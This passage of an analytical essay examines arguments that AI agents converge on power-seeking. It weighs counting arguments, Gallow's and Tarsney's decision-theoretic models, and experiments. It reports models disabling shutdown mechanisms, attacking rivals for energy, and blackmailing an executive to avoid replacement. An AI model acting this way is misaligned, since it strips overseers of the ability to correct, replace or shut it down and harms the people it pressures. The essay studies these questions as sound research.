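The CoinRun player also gives the critics some support. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay noted that the researchers corrected the player's mistake by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the player learned to go to the coin. The same reviewer asked what counting goals still contributes once we weight each goal by how likely training is to produce it. If a tossed coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its chance of landing heads are wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance is close to 0.6.

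Another participant answered that weighting is how one counts unequal possibilities, and that most goals are unlike ours on every reasonable measure. The reviewer replied that this argument would prove too much. Nobody can derive from the mathematics of networks that they will recognise images, or that assistants will follow instructions in languages their instruction training did not cover, but networks do generalise in these ways.

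The discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety* reached a similar point. One commenter imagined an enormous network with random settings. Some settings would make it superintelligent, and surely only a tiny fraction of those would make it friendly. The post's author agreed that this was a reasonable place to start, but suggested making the same argument about DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs because it selects for legs.

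We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects for "doesn't kill us" as reliably as evolution selected for legs. The author therefore allowed that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers train AI. This seems to me the right conclusion from the exchange. It also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's count of the goals compatible with training, because it doesn't include a way to weight those goals.

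### What trained models have done

Experiments can show some of what training favours. In one of the earliest, which OpenAI published in 2020, two simulated teams played tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps, earning rewards only for hiding and finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. Carlsmith read this as agents discovering that resources are useful. But the hiders ignored the ramps until the seekers began using them, which suggests that they responded to a particular threat and had no general tendency to collect things.

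Language models are a harder case because their training text includes a great deal about survival and power. In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research gave language-model agents a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's model o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled it in 7 of 100.

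Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the test with wording that made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared in both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

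In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Palisade's researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish then tested more models and wordings. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance, but some models interfered with shutdown even when expressly told not to, in one set-up as often as 97 percent of the time. They also resisted more when the prompt emphasised that they would not run again. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain a good part of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

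The explanation from ambiguity also conflicts with convergence less than it seems to. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro predicted the chess robot would do. If the resistance stops once the instructions rank shutdown above the problems, the model's aim was probably something like "do what the instructions ask", and resisting no longer serves that aim. On this reading, the experiment supports the idea that agents protect themselves when doing so helps with their task. It also shows that a sentence of instructions can remove their reason to protect themselves, which is hard to predict by counting possible goals.

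Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami studied resources in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Their agents lived on a simulated grid, used up energy, and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and nobody told them to survive. When energy was very scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80 percent of cases. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure through a zone of deadly poison, the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 percent in some models. These refusals may be good evidence of self-preservation, but they may equally reflect what the models have learned about games, in which the player is normally meant to stay alive even if the rules don't mention it.

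In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the most widely reported experiment, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's plans, blackmail almost disappeared.

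That comparison is the best part of the design, because it ties the behaviour to a reason. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and a secret affair in a short set of emails looks as if it was put there to be used, so a model might simply be continuing a thriller. The evidence on this is mixed. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised the situation as fictional, but a model's statements about its beliefs are not reliable evidence of why it acted.

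All these language models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since trained much more capable ones by different methods, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. How the behaviour changed with the set-up is more informative than how often it occurred.

### Amodei and the argument from messiness

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew on his company's experiments to discuss the power-seeking argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei objected that pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as if it were proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often neat stories about those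 systems turn out to be wrong.

Amodei singled out what he called a hidden assumption, that an AI pursues one coherent, narrow goal and judges everything by its consequences for that goal. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motives and characters picked up from the human writing they are trained on. Amodei still thought a model might come to seek power, for example by adopting a character from stories about AI rebellions or by drawing extreme moral conclusions, and he took the blackmail results as a warning. He rejected the claims that power-seeking is inevitable and that one can predict it without studying training.

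Yudkowsky accused him of attacking a straw man. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many respects but saw major problems in it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review objected that the single goal was not a hidden assumption but a conclusion people had argued for carefully. An agent can value many things and still behave as if it valued only one, because it will put nearly everything into whichever value takes longest to satisfy.

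The commenter is right that a second value does not guarantee balanced behaviour. Suppose an AI cares about songs and statues. It gets a utility of 1 − 1/*s*² from *s* units of resources used on songs and 1 − 1/√*t* from *t* units used on statues. With a million units available, it does best to put about 1,600 into songs and the rest into statues.

But this AI would have little reason to fight for more, since its total utility is already about 1.999 and can never exceed 2. The example covers how a maximiser divides up what it has, but not whether it will try to get more. It also assumes that the AI is a maximiser, which Amodei doubted.

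Another critic argued that competition in markets, biology and computer security shows how effective it is to choose actions by their consequences. In this critic's view, an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from it, or somebody would soon build a stronger one that had the tendency. A defender of Amodei replied that a programming agent might understand that ruling the world would help it finish some software and still just write the software, much as people often find an argument sound without being moved by it. The defender's reason was that training had shaped the agent to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code gets written.

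An agent like the defender's programmer is possible, and much of what present models do fits that description. The critic has a stronger case about competition, because a company that wants an AI to run a business for years will reward results and may not care how the AI gets them. Both claims are about which systems developers will train and what the training will do, so neither follows from the number of possible goals that power would help achieve.

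### Evidence about agents that do not exist yet

An experiment on a language model can refute a claim that such behaviour never happens, or that it always does, but it can't directly measure the behaviour of a far more capable agent. Even for the tested model, the measurement is imprecise. If the model resists shutdown in none of 100 runs, its true rate in that situation could still be about 3 percent, since a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of never resisting in 100 runs. The result doesn't limit what the rate could be in a different situation.

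Greater ability would also change the agent's reasons. A model may leave its off switch alone because it does not want to interfere, because it has not thought of doing so, or because it expects to fail. Only the last two reasons become weaker as models improve. A weak model may also resist because it has misunderstood its instructions, a mistake that a better model might not make. So today's rates of resistance could understate or overstate how often later models will resist. Disabling a script to finish a maths problem is also far less extreme than what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

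*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises them for offering no theory that data could refute. Goal Pursuit does make predictions about the agents we have, although a forecast about minds that nobody has built is hard to test. If a model protects itself as a means to its task, it should stop when shutdown no longer interferes with the task, and it should become more cautious as the penalty for getting caught rises. If it protects itself because it is acting out a character, changing the story should affect its behaviour more than changing the consequences. Researchers can vary the story and the consequences separately, and repeat the test on each new generation of models to see whether behaviour follows the consequences more closely as ability grows.

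## What does Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" show?

Insiders who attacked counting arguments denied that an AI's goals are anything like a random draw from all possible goals. Gallow grants the random draw and asks what would follow from it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and uses decision theory to work out which choices Sia would probably make. When readers of a June 2023 draft questioned his assumptions, Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural draw he could think of, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis.

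Gallow finds that random desires bias Sia towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Only the bias towards keeping desires matches an entry on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards surviving, thinking better, improving technology or acquiring resources.

### A billionaire and a quart of milk

The paper starts with the downsides of pursuing resources and self-improvement. Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. He then supposes Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If Sia stopped to improve its mind or gather resources, you would wait longer for your milk.

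Grace had made both points in 2022. Her remark about romance and ruling the universe follows the same logic as the billionaire example, and her player in a timed chess game is in the same position as Sia with the milk. Gallow also explains how people overlook the downsides of pursuing something useful. They say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get it, argue only for Goal Realization, and then draw conclusions that require Goal Pursuit.

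Gallow says that his later results don't depend on whether this persuades anyone. His own contribution begins with the random draw.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow's model has a finite number of "worlds", each a complete way things might turn out, including all of history. Sia's desires give each world *W* a number D(*W*), which is higher the better *W* satisfies them. For each act A it could choose, Sia has a probability P_A(*W*) that *W* will come about if it does A. Sia maximises expected utility, which for A is the sum of D(*W*) × P_A(*W*) over all worlds.

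Since we don't know Sia's desires, we treat each D(*W*) as a random quantity. Gallow calls the desires "sampled randomly" if the draw meets three conditions.

- Equal expectation: D(*W*) has the same average, μ, for every world.
- Symmetry: D(*W*) is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as it is to be below μ by that amount.
- Independence: learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

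Gallow also assumes that the numbers vary continuously, so exact ties have probability zero. Several readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption, because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly.

Gallow also distinguishes two kinds of decision. In a "small world" decision, the same world could result from different acts, because the description of the world leaves out what Sia did. In a "grand world" decision, the description includes what Sia did, so each world could result from only one act.

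For example, Sia might want to calculate the digits of pi, and could take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. If the worlds specify only how many digits Sia ends up with, the break looks attractive whenever it leads to more digits. If they also specify how Sia spent its time, Sia may dislike the interruption. Gallow thinks that real agents face grand world decisions, and that we shouldn't assume that Sia has no such dislikes when we ask whether it would disempower humanity. So the grand world model can include the drawbacks that he and Grace describe. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues, among others, assumed small worlds.

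### Five propositions

According to Proposition 1, if two acts A and B give the worlds different probabilities, infinitely many desires favour A and infinitely many favour B. To prove it, we find a set of worlds that is more probable under A than under B. Suppose Sia values every world in this set at 1 and every other world at 0. The expected utility of each act is then the probability of the set under that act, so A has the higher expected utility. The same is true for any other two numbers, as long as the worlds in the set get the higher one, so infinitely many desires favour A. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that infinitely many favour B.

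Gallow states in Proposition 2 that for any act A in a grand world decision, infinitely many desires make A better than all the alternatives. One such desire is for Sia to value every world in which it does A at 1 and every other world at 0.

In a small world decision, there can be a choice that no desires make uniquely best. Suppose Sia can bring about any world it likes with certainty, or press a button that picks a world at random. The button's expected utility is an average of the worlds' utilities, which can't be higher than the utility of the best world. So no desires make pressing the button uniquely best. In a grand world decision, Sia might press it because it likes surprises.

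Neither result is a problem for the convergence thesis, which is that certain choices are likely, with exceptions allowed. Proposition 3 is about probability. According to it, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, in both small and grand worlds.

We can see why by reflecting Sia's desires around the average, so that a world worth 3 more than μ becomes worth 3 less, and so on for every world. Because of symmetry and independence, the reflected desires are just as probable as the original ones. But they reverse Sia's preference between A and B, so neither preference can be more probable than the other. (Gallow's proof uses a tool called characteristic functions, but it relies on the same symmetry.)

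This still leaves room for convergence when Sia has more than two acts to choose from. If Sia can only seize a power station or leave it alone, each is equally likely to be the better act. With more acts, one can be the best more often than the others, even though the two acts in any pair are equally likely to be the better one.

Proposition 4 describes one way this happens. It needs a stronger assumption, that the values of the worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by its magnitude:

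‖P_A‖ = the square root of the sum of P_A(*W*)² over all worlds.

An act whose result is certain has magnitude 1. An act that is equally likely to lead to each of four worlds has magnitude √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. According to Proposition 4, the higher an act's magnitude in a grand world decision, the more likely it is to be the best act.

Suppose Sia has three acts to choose from. The first is certain to lead to one particular world, and each of the other two could lead to any of four worlds of its own, all equally likely. The first act is the best of the three about 39.8 percent of the time, and each of the others about 30.1 percent. But if we compare any two acts, each is better half the time.

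This is because the expected utility of an uncertain act is an average of four values. High and low values partly cancel out, so the average is usually close to μ. The value of the certain act is more often extreme because it is a single draw. The certain act is therefore also the worst of the three about 39.8 percent of the time, and comes second only about 20 percent of the time.

Gallow's proof of Proposition 4 contains a slip, though the result survives for three or more acts. He writes the probability that the first act is the best as

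∫ φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*‖P₁‖/‖P₂‖) × Φ(*x*‖P₁‖/‖P₃‖) × … d*x*,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. He argues that every Φ gets larger as ‖P₁‖ grows. This is true when *x* is positive, but when *x* is negative, every Φ gets smaller. With only two acts, the gains and losses cancel exactly, and the probability stays at 1/2, as Proposition 3 requires. With three or more, the gains are larger than the losses, because each Φ is multiplied by other factors that are above 1/2 when *x* is positive and below 1/2 when it is negative.

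More worryingly, magnitude in Proposition 4 depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we describe the result of the certain act in more detail, as four equally likely worlds that differ in tomorrow's weather, its magnitude falls to 1/2 and its advantage disappears. No real act leads to a single complete history of the universe, so to use the result we would need to know which acts leave more histories open and how evenly they spread the probability across them.

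According to Proposition 5, in a grand world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. To be the best, an act must beat each of its *n* − 1 rivals, and it beats each one with probability 1/2. If these results were independent, the probability of beating every rival would be exactly 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But an act that has beaten one rival probably has a high expected utility, which makes it more likely to beat the next, so the true probability can't be lower than that.

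Proposition 3 also implies that no act can be the best more than half the time, because the best act must beat any given rival.

### Decisions in several stages

One commenter on the draft objected that single decisions are irrelevant to the thesis, because convergence is about putting yourself in a better position for later. Gallow turns to later choices in the second half of the paper. To do so, he first needs an account of how a rational agent plans ahead, and there are two main views. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes those predictions as fixed when deciding what to do now. A "resolute" chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if deviating later would be better by its own standards.

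In Gallow's example, Sia wants only paperclips, and a predictor that is never wrong has studied its program. If the predictor expected Sia to hand over one paperclip at stage 2, it has already given Sia 100. At stage 1, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Suppose Sia always picks the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, as evidential decision theory recommends. If Sia hasn't heard the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it hands over the paperclip, because that would mean it has the 100. Once it has heard the prediction, handing over the paperclip would only leave it with one fewer.

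A sophisticated Sia foresees that it will keep the paperclip if it hears the prediction, so it expects to end up with nothing unless it gives up the 90. It therefore gives up the 90, later hands over the 1, and is left with 9. A resolute Sia refuses to give up the 90, hands over the 1 whatever it hears, and is left with 99. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

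If Sia is resolute, it makes a single choice among complete plans, so the five propositions apply to plans just as they applied to acts. Some first moves are then more likely than others because more plans begin with them.

Gallow illustrates this with a game in which Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it or wait. Taking a prize ends the game. Suppose there are five prizes, and Sia has to take the last one if it gets that far. There are then five plans, one for each prize. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, each plan is the best with probability 1/5. Four of the five plans begin with waiting, so a resolute Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

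A sophisticated Sia compares prize *a* with the later prize it expects to choose, which is the best of the other four. It prefers *a* to any one of the others half the time, but it prefers *a* to all four only 20 percent of the time, so it also waits 80 percent of the time. Gallow warns that the two kinds of chooser need not agree so closely in other decisions.

If the draw meets only the three basic conditions, the values of some prizes may vary more than those of others. The minimum and maximum probabilities for a single act still apply to taking *a*, so the probability that Sia waits is between 1/2 and 15/16.

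The arithmetic is the same as in Turner and colleagues' permutation count. With four charging docks in place of the later prizes, the fully patient robot avoids its switch in 80 percent of placements, and their count holds even if the values aren't independent. So Gallow's decision theory doesn't make this effect smaller than the insiders found, but he disagrees with them about what it means.

The game also illustrates an objection to Proposition 3 from the commenter on the draft, who pointed out that comparing two complete plans doesn't tell us which first move is more likely. Sia might be equally likely to prefer either of two long plans, only one of which starts by improving its technology, even if almost all the best plans start that way. The commenter is right about the logic. In the game, Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but is much more likely to wait than to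 take *a*.

The commenter then described a case where improving technology would let Sia make changes ten times as large, without giving it any more actions. Gallow's draw doesn't favor improving technology here. If equally many plans follow each first move, and each plan leads to a different world, then no first move is more likely than another. Larger changes would help only if distant worlds were more likely than nearby ones to be very good, and independence rules that out.

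### Keeping one's desires

The bias towards keeping desires has a similar explanation. Gallow lets Sia choose whether to keep or change its present desires before it chooses between *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, the new ones will make it choose *a*.

Suppose first that Sia cares only about which prize it gets. If it now prefers *a*, it doesn't mind whether its desires change, because it will get *a* either way. If it prefers *b*, it will want to keep its desires. So it never has a reason to change them.

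In a grand world, Sia may also care about the change itself. Changing its desires leads to one world, where it has changed and gets *a*. Keeping them lets Sia pick the better of two worlds, one with *a* and one with *b*. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that the best of the three is one in which Sia keeps its desires.

Changing its desires wouldn't alter the number of choices Sia has to make later, but Sia would make them based on desires it doesn't have now. A later choice is useful to the present Sia only if its present desires will guide that choice. This is close to Bostrom's original reason for expecting goal preservation. If Sia could bind itself to choose *b* even after the change, two plans would begin with keeping its desires and two with changing them, and the bias would disappear.

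Gallow calls goal preservation the most plausible entry on Bostrom's list but doesn't think it applies in every case. Suppose Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing it changes that goal to pressing the right one. Then Sia can't pursue its goal without losing it.

The result doesn't amount to a bias towards staying alive either. Gallow explained in a comment under the draft that if Sia dies, it hasn't retained its desires, but it hasn't changed them either. Sia also doesn't have to be alive for its desires to be satisfied, because they are about the whole history of the world.

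### Why more choices need not mean survival or power

Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices is not necessarily a bias towards survival, even though an agent that is dead or switched off has no more choices to make. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so a Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan will probably play. Such a Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices, even though they don't guarantee any.

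If the game has at most five rounds, there are six plans, and five of them start with roulette. If all six were equally likely, Sia would play in the first round 83 percent of the time.

But the plans are not equally likely, because roulette leaves a lot to chance, and Proposition 4 makes plans that do so less likely. Gallow described the same conflict in his reply to the commenter who raised technology. Plans that seek power have an advantage because there are more of them, and a disadvantage because they are less predictable. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's example, but we can calculate this for the roulette game.

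| Plan | Chance of surviving | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | 100% | 1.00 |
| Play once, then stop | 83% | 0.85 |
| Play twice, then stop | 69% | 0.73 |
| Play three times, then stop | 58% | 0.63 |
| Play four times, then stop | 48% | 0.55 |
| Play all five rounds | 40% | 0.49 |

If desires are normally distributed and no two plans can lead to the same world, the safe plan is best about 24 percent of the time. That is more often than any other plan, and more than the 1/6 expected if all six were equally likely to be best. But one of the five roulette plans is best the other 76 percent of the time, so Proposition 4 weakens Gallow's example without overturning it.

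The example depends on the game's odd rule that Sia can have further choices only if it first risks its life. Suppose instead that the safe option lets Sia choose one of ten prizes. Ten plans now begin with safety and five with roulette, and the safe plans also leave less to chance, so Sia chooses the safe option more than two thirds of the time. The roulette game shows that a bias towards more choices is different from a bias towards survival, but the first will often produce the second in ordinary situations, where Sia must stay alive to keep its choices open. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions.

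His case against equating choices with power is stronger. Sia might face fewer choices in a world without people, even though nobody could switch it off, because other agents force us to make decisions. More options also take longer to think about, and having more of them than others do can cause resentment and competition. An agent could reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has put together. Sia might still gain by removing people, but we can't tell whether it would from the number of choices it would face later.

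The bias towards leaving less to chance doesn't clearly favour power either. Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it has become more intelligent, so improving its mind may leave more to chance. If Sia is very disruptive, its death may even make history more predictable. A reader suggested that Sia would want to eliminate other agents to make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that a plan to kill everyone depends on how people respond at each stage, so it could be less predictable than leaving them alone, even if the world would be very orderly afterwards.

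### From "more likely" to "likely"

Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia chooses an act with a probability above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of acts available. With three acts available, a 39.8 percent chance of choosing the certain act counts as a bias towards it, although Sia will probably choose one of the others. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. In the same way, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

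For a single plan this is clearly right, since no plan can be the best more than half the time. But many plans could lead to the same disaster. In the prize game, each plan that begins with waiting has a probability of only 20 percent, but together they make waiting 80 percent likely. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, Gallow would have to consider together all the plans in which Sia disempowers humanity, and he has no way to count them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the default outcome has the same problem.

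Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", because for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a randomly chosen Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. His results can't establish that the thesis is mostly false, because Bostrom claimed that convergence holds in a wide range of situations, which is compatible with some exceptions. To refute him, Gallow would need to show that the exceptions are common among the decisions an advanced AI would face, and he says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. Tarsney reads the paper more cautiously, as showing that convergent power-seeking lacks support and not as a full case against it.

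Gallow gives good support for his more modest conclusion that random desires and instrumental rationality do not by themselves make existential catastrophe the default outcome. The result depends on which decisions Sia faces and how its options branch. He ends by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

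## Can the claim that power serves most goals be repaired?

Gallow's results depend on how he samples Sia's desires, and most of his early critics objected to his method of sampling. Some thought that a more realistic sample would again lead to power-seeking, while one thought that we could learn nothing from any sample of "most goals". Two years later, Tarsney tried to rebuild the thesis from weaker assumptions.

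### The replies to Gallow's draft

Gallow posted *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, on 14 June 2023. Jeremy Gillen raised the most detailed objection, that none of the decisions in Gallow's draft included anything like the means on Bostrom's list. Their exchange appears in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a page on the LessWrong forum.

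Gillen proposed a world of 1,000 numbers in which an agent acts a million times and can gain technology that makes its later changes ten times as large. If an ordinary action changes one number by 0.01, the agent's changes can add up to 10,000 with its original technology and almost 100,000 with the better technology. Gillen thought it clear that the vast majority of random goals would lead an agent to gain this greater control early and use it later.

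Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision rather than about a particular model, and that he was "not at all confident" what random desires would favour in this model.

Whether Gillen is right depends on whether the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose Sia can bring about one of two worlds with its present technology, or improve the technology first and then bring about one of two others. If the values of all four worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia improves its technology half the time. But small changes lead to similar worlds, so the two worlds within reach of present technology may be so alike that Sia values them practically equally. They then count as one draw, while the other two worlds, which differ a lot, still count as two. In that case Sia improves its technology with probability 2/3, because two of the three draws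 require the better technology.

Two commenters criticised the independence assumption, and one of them suggested using a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that can give similar worlds similar values. One of Gallow's main results would still hold after this change. For any two plans A and B, Sia would be as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, provided that every world has the same average value and that any assignment of values to worlds is as probable as its reflection around that average. But as the example with four worlds shows, Sia could then have a bias towards technology that Gallow did not find.

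Gallow accepted that critics would most naturally object to how he assigned probabilities to desires. He asked them which distribution they would use instead to make sense of the claim that Sia will probably seek power and resources.

Another commenter thought this question had no good answer. The commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion but thought the decisive objection was that the notion of "most goals" is arbitrary at best. On this view, the only non-arbitrary probabilities for an AI's goals are those its actual training process produces. Gallow had anticipated this in the draft, writing that if we train Sia for a task, we might expect it to want to perform that task. He called this a fair concern and set it aside.

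Gallow can reasonably set aside the question of whether a random draw of goals is realistic, because he is arguing against the thesis. If random goals don't make catastrophe the default outcome, defenders of the thesis can't rely on a random draw, realistic or not. But anyone who uses such a draw to defend the thesis has to address whether it is realistic, because that is the insiders' objection to counting arguments.

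The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cited Gallow's work when they wrote that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney thinks there is "something importantly right" about the idea that power is useful for most goals, and he tries to state it more precisely than Bostrom did and more generally than the power-seeking theorems do. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree offers the agent a set of lotteries, one for every strategy it could follow from there.

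The agent's utilities for the outcomes represent its final goals. Its preferences between positions represent its instrumental goals, because it values a position only for the lotteries available there. Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a goal distribution that meets three conditions.

- Symmetric: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as every reshuffling of it.
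- Regular: the distribution rules out no range of utility functions.
- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

A "random agent" has a utility function of this kind, maximises expected utility, and chooses at random between options it values equally. Tarsney wants the conditions to reflect only our ignorance of the agent's goals, so he does not assume that the utilities are independent.

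This answers the forum objection only in part. Suppose the three outcomes are 100 paperclips, 101 paperclips and a flood. Most agents will value the first two about equally. But we can't expect this under symmetry, because any assignment of utilities must be just as likely as the one that swaps the utilities of 101 paperclips and the flood. Symmetric utilities can depend on one another, for example when an agent that likes one outcome tends to like them all, but they can't depend on how similar the outcomes are.

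Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions. Each concerns a choice between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one.

- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher position.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

A ranking counts as convergent only if it holds for every goal distribution that meets the three conditions.

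### Four rankings by power

Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and he considers four meanings of "wider".

| Ranking | A position gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence Tarsney claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
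| Interiority | it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it ranks higher by inclusion once we relabel the other's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | it ranks higher by interiority once we relabel the other's outcomes | Strict |

The simplest case is inclusion, where one option offers every outcome the other does and more. Suppose door A leads to outcome 1, and door B lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2. An agent with randomly chosen goals prefers outcome 2 half the time and then takes door B. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it picks one at random, so it takes door B three quarters of the time. Convergence is strict because the larger set of outcomes is never worse and is better for some goals.

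Interiority requires more. Suppose that from a weak position an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 60 percent and each of the others 20 percent. From a strong position it can give any one outcome 80 percent and each of the others 10 percent. An agent that assigns the outcomes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.70 in the weak position and 0.85 in the strong one. The strong position is better for every agent that does not value all three outcomes equally, because there the agent can always shift a little more probability to an outcome it likes better than it could from the weak position.

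Gallow had warned that a definition can make the usefulness of power trivial, and Tarsney accepts that these two results are elementary. But he argues that they tell us something about costs as well. An agent that gains from a more powerful position will run some risk to reach it. In the example, suppose that trying for the strong position leads, with probability *p*, to the worst outcome for certain. The agent will try if

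(1 − *p*) × 0.85 > 0.70, that is, *p* < 17.6 percent.

If the agent's middle outcome were as good as its best one, it would accept a risk of up to 11 percent, and if the middle outcome were as bad as the worst, up to 25 percent. So every such agent will accept some risk for this kind of power, but how much depends on its goals.

Tarsney also argues that the two rankings cover some of the means on the usual lists. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so by inclusion, survival ranks above death. Free information never removes a lottery, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because it takes a lot of idealisation to say they help with every possible end.

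His argument about survival relies on outcomes that leave out part of what happens. If an outcome includes whether the agent lived, an agent that survives and does nothing can't produce the outcome in which it died. In Gallow's "grand worlds", two different choices never lead to the same outcome, so inclusion and interiority never rank one choice above another. Permuted interiority doesn't either, because no position leaves all the outcomes open.

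Permuted inclusion can still rank choices in a grand world. Suppose door A leads to outcome 1, and door B offers a choice between outcomes 2 and 3. If we replace outcome 1 with outcome 2 behind door A, door B offers everything that door A does and more. Under any symmetric distribution of preferences without ties, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so an agent with randomly drawn preferences takes door B two thirds of the time. The same effect makes Sia wait in Gallow's prize game.

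Tarsney treats the same problem as a possible dislike of power-seeking itself. He agrees that such a dislike would rule out absolute convergence, because an agent might hate seeking power more than it wants anything power could bring. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it, so weaker forms of convergence could still hold. The example of the doors supports him on this.

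### A mistake about relabelling

The two rankings that use relabelling need a correction. Tarsney allows any relabelling and claims that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled version, but this is false for some relabellings.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Right | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Moving the labels round in a circle turns Left into Right, so they count as equally powerful. Now suppose the agent finds one outcome good and the other two worthless, and each outcome is equally likely to be the good one. It prefers Left only if the good one is outcome 1, so it chooses Right two thirds of the time. If instead it finds one outcome worthless and the other two good, it chooses Left two thirds of the time. (These distributions are not regular, but giving every other range of utility functions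 a tiny probability makes them so.) Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on the distribution, so even weak convergence fails. The result about permuted interiority also fails, because its proof uses the false claim.

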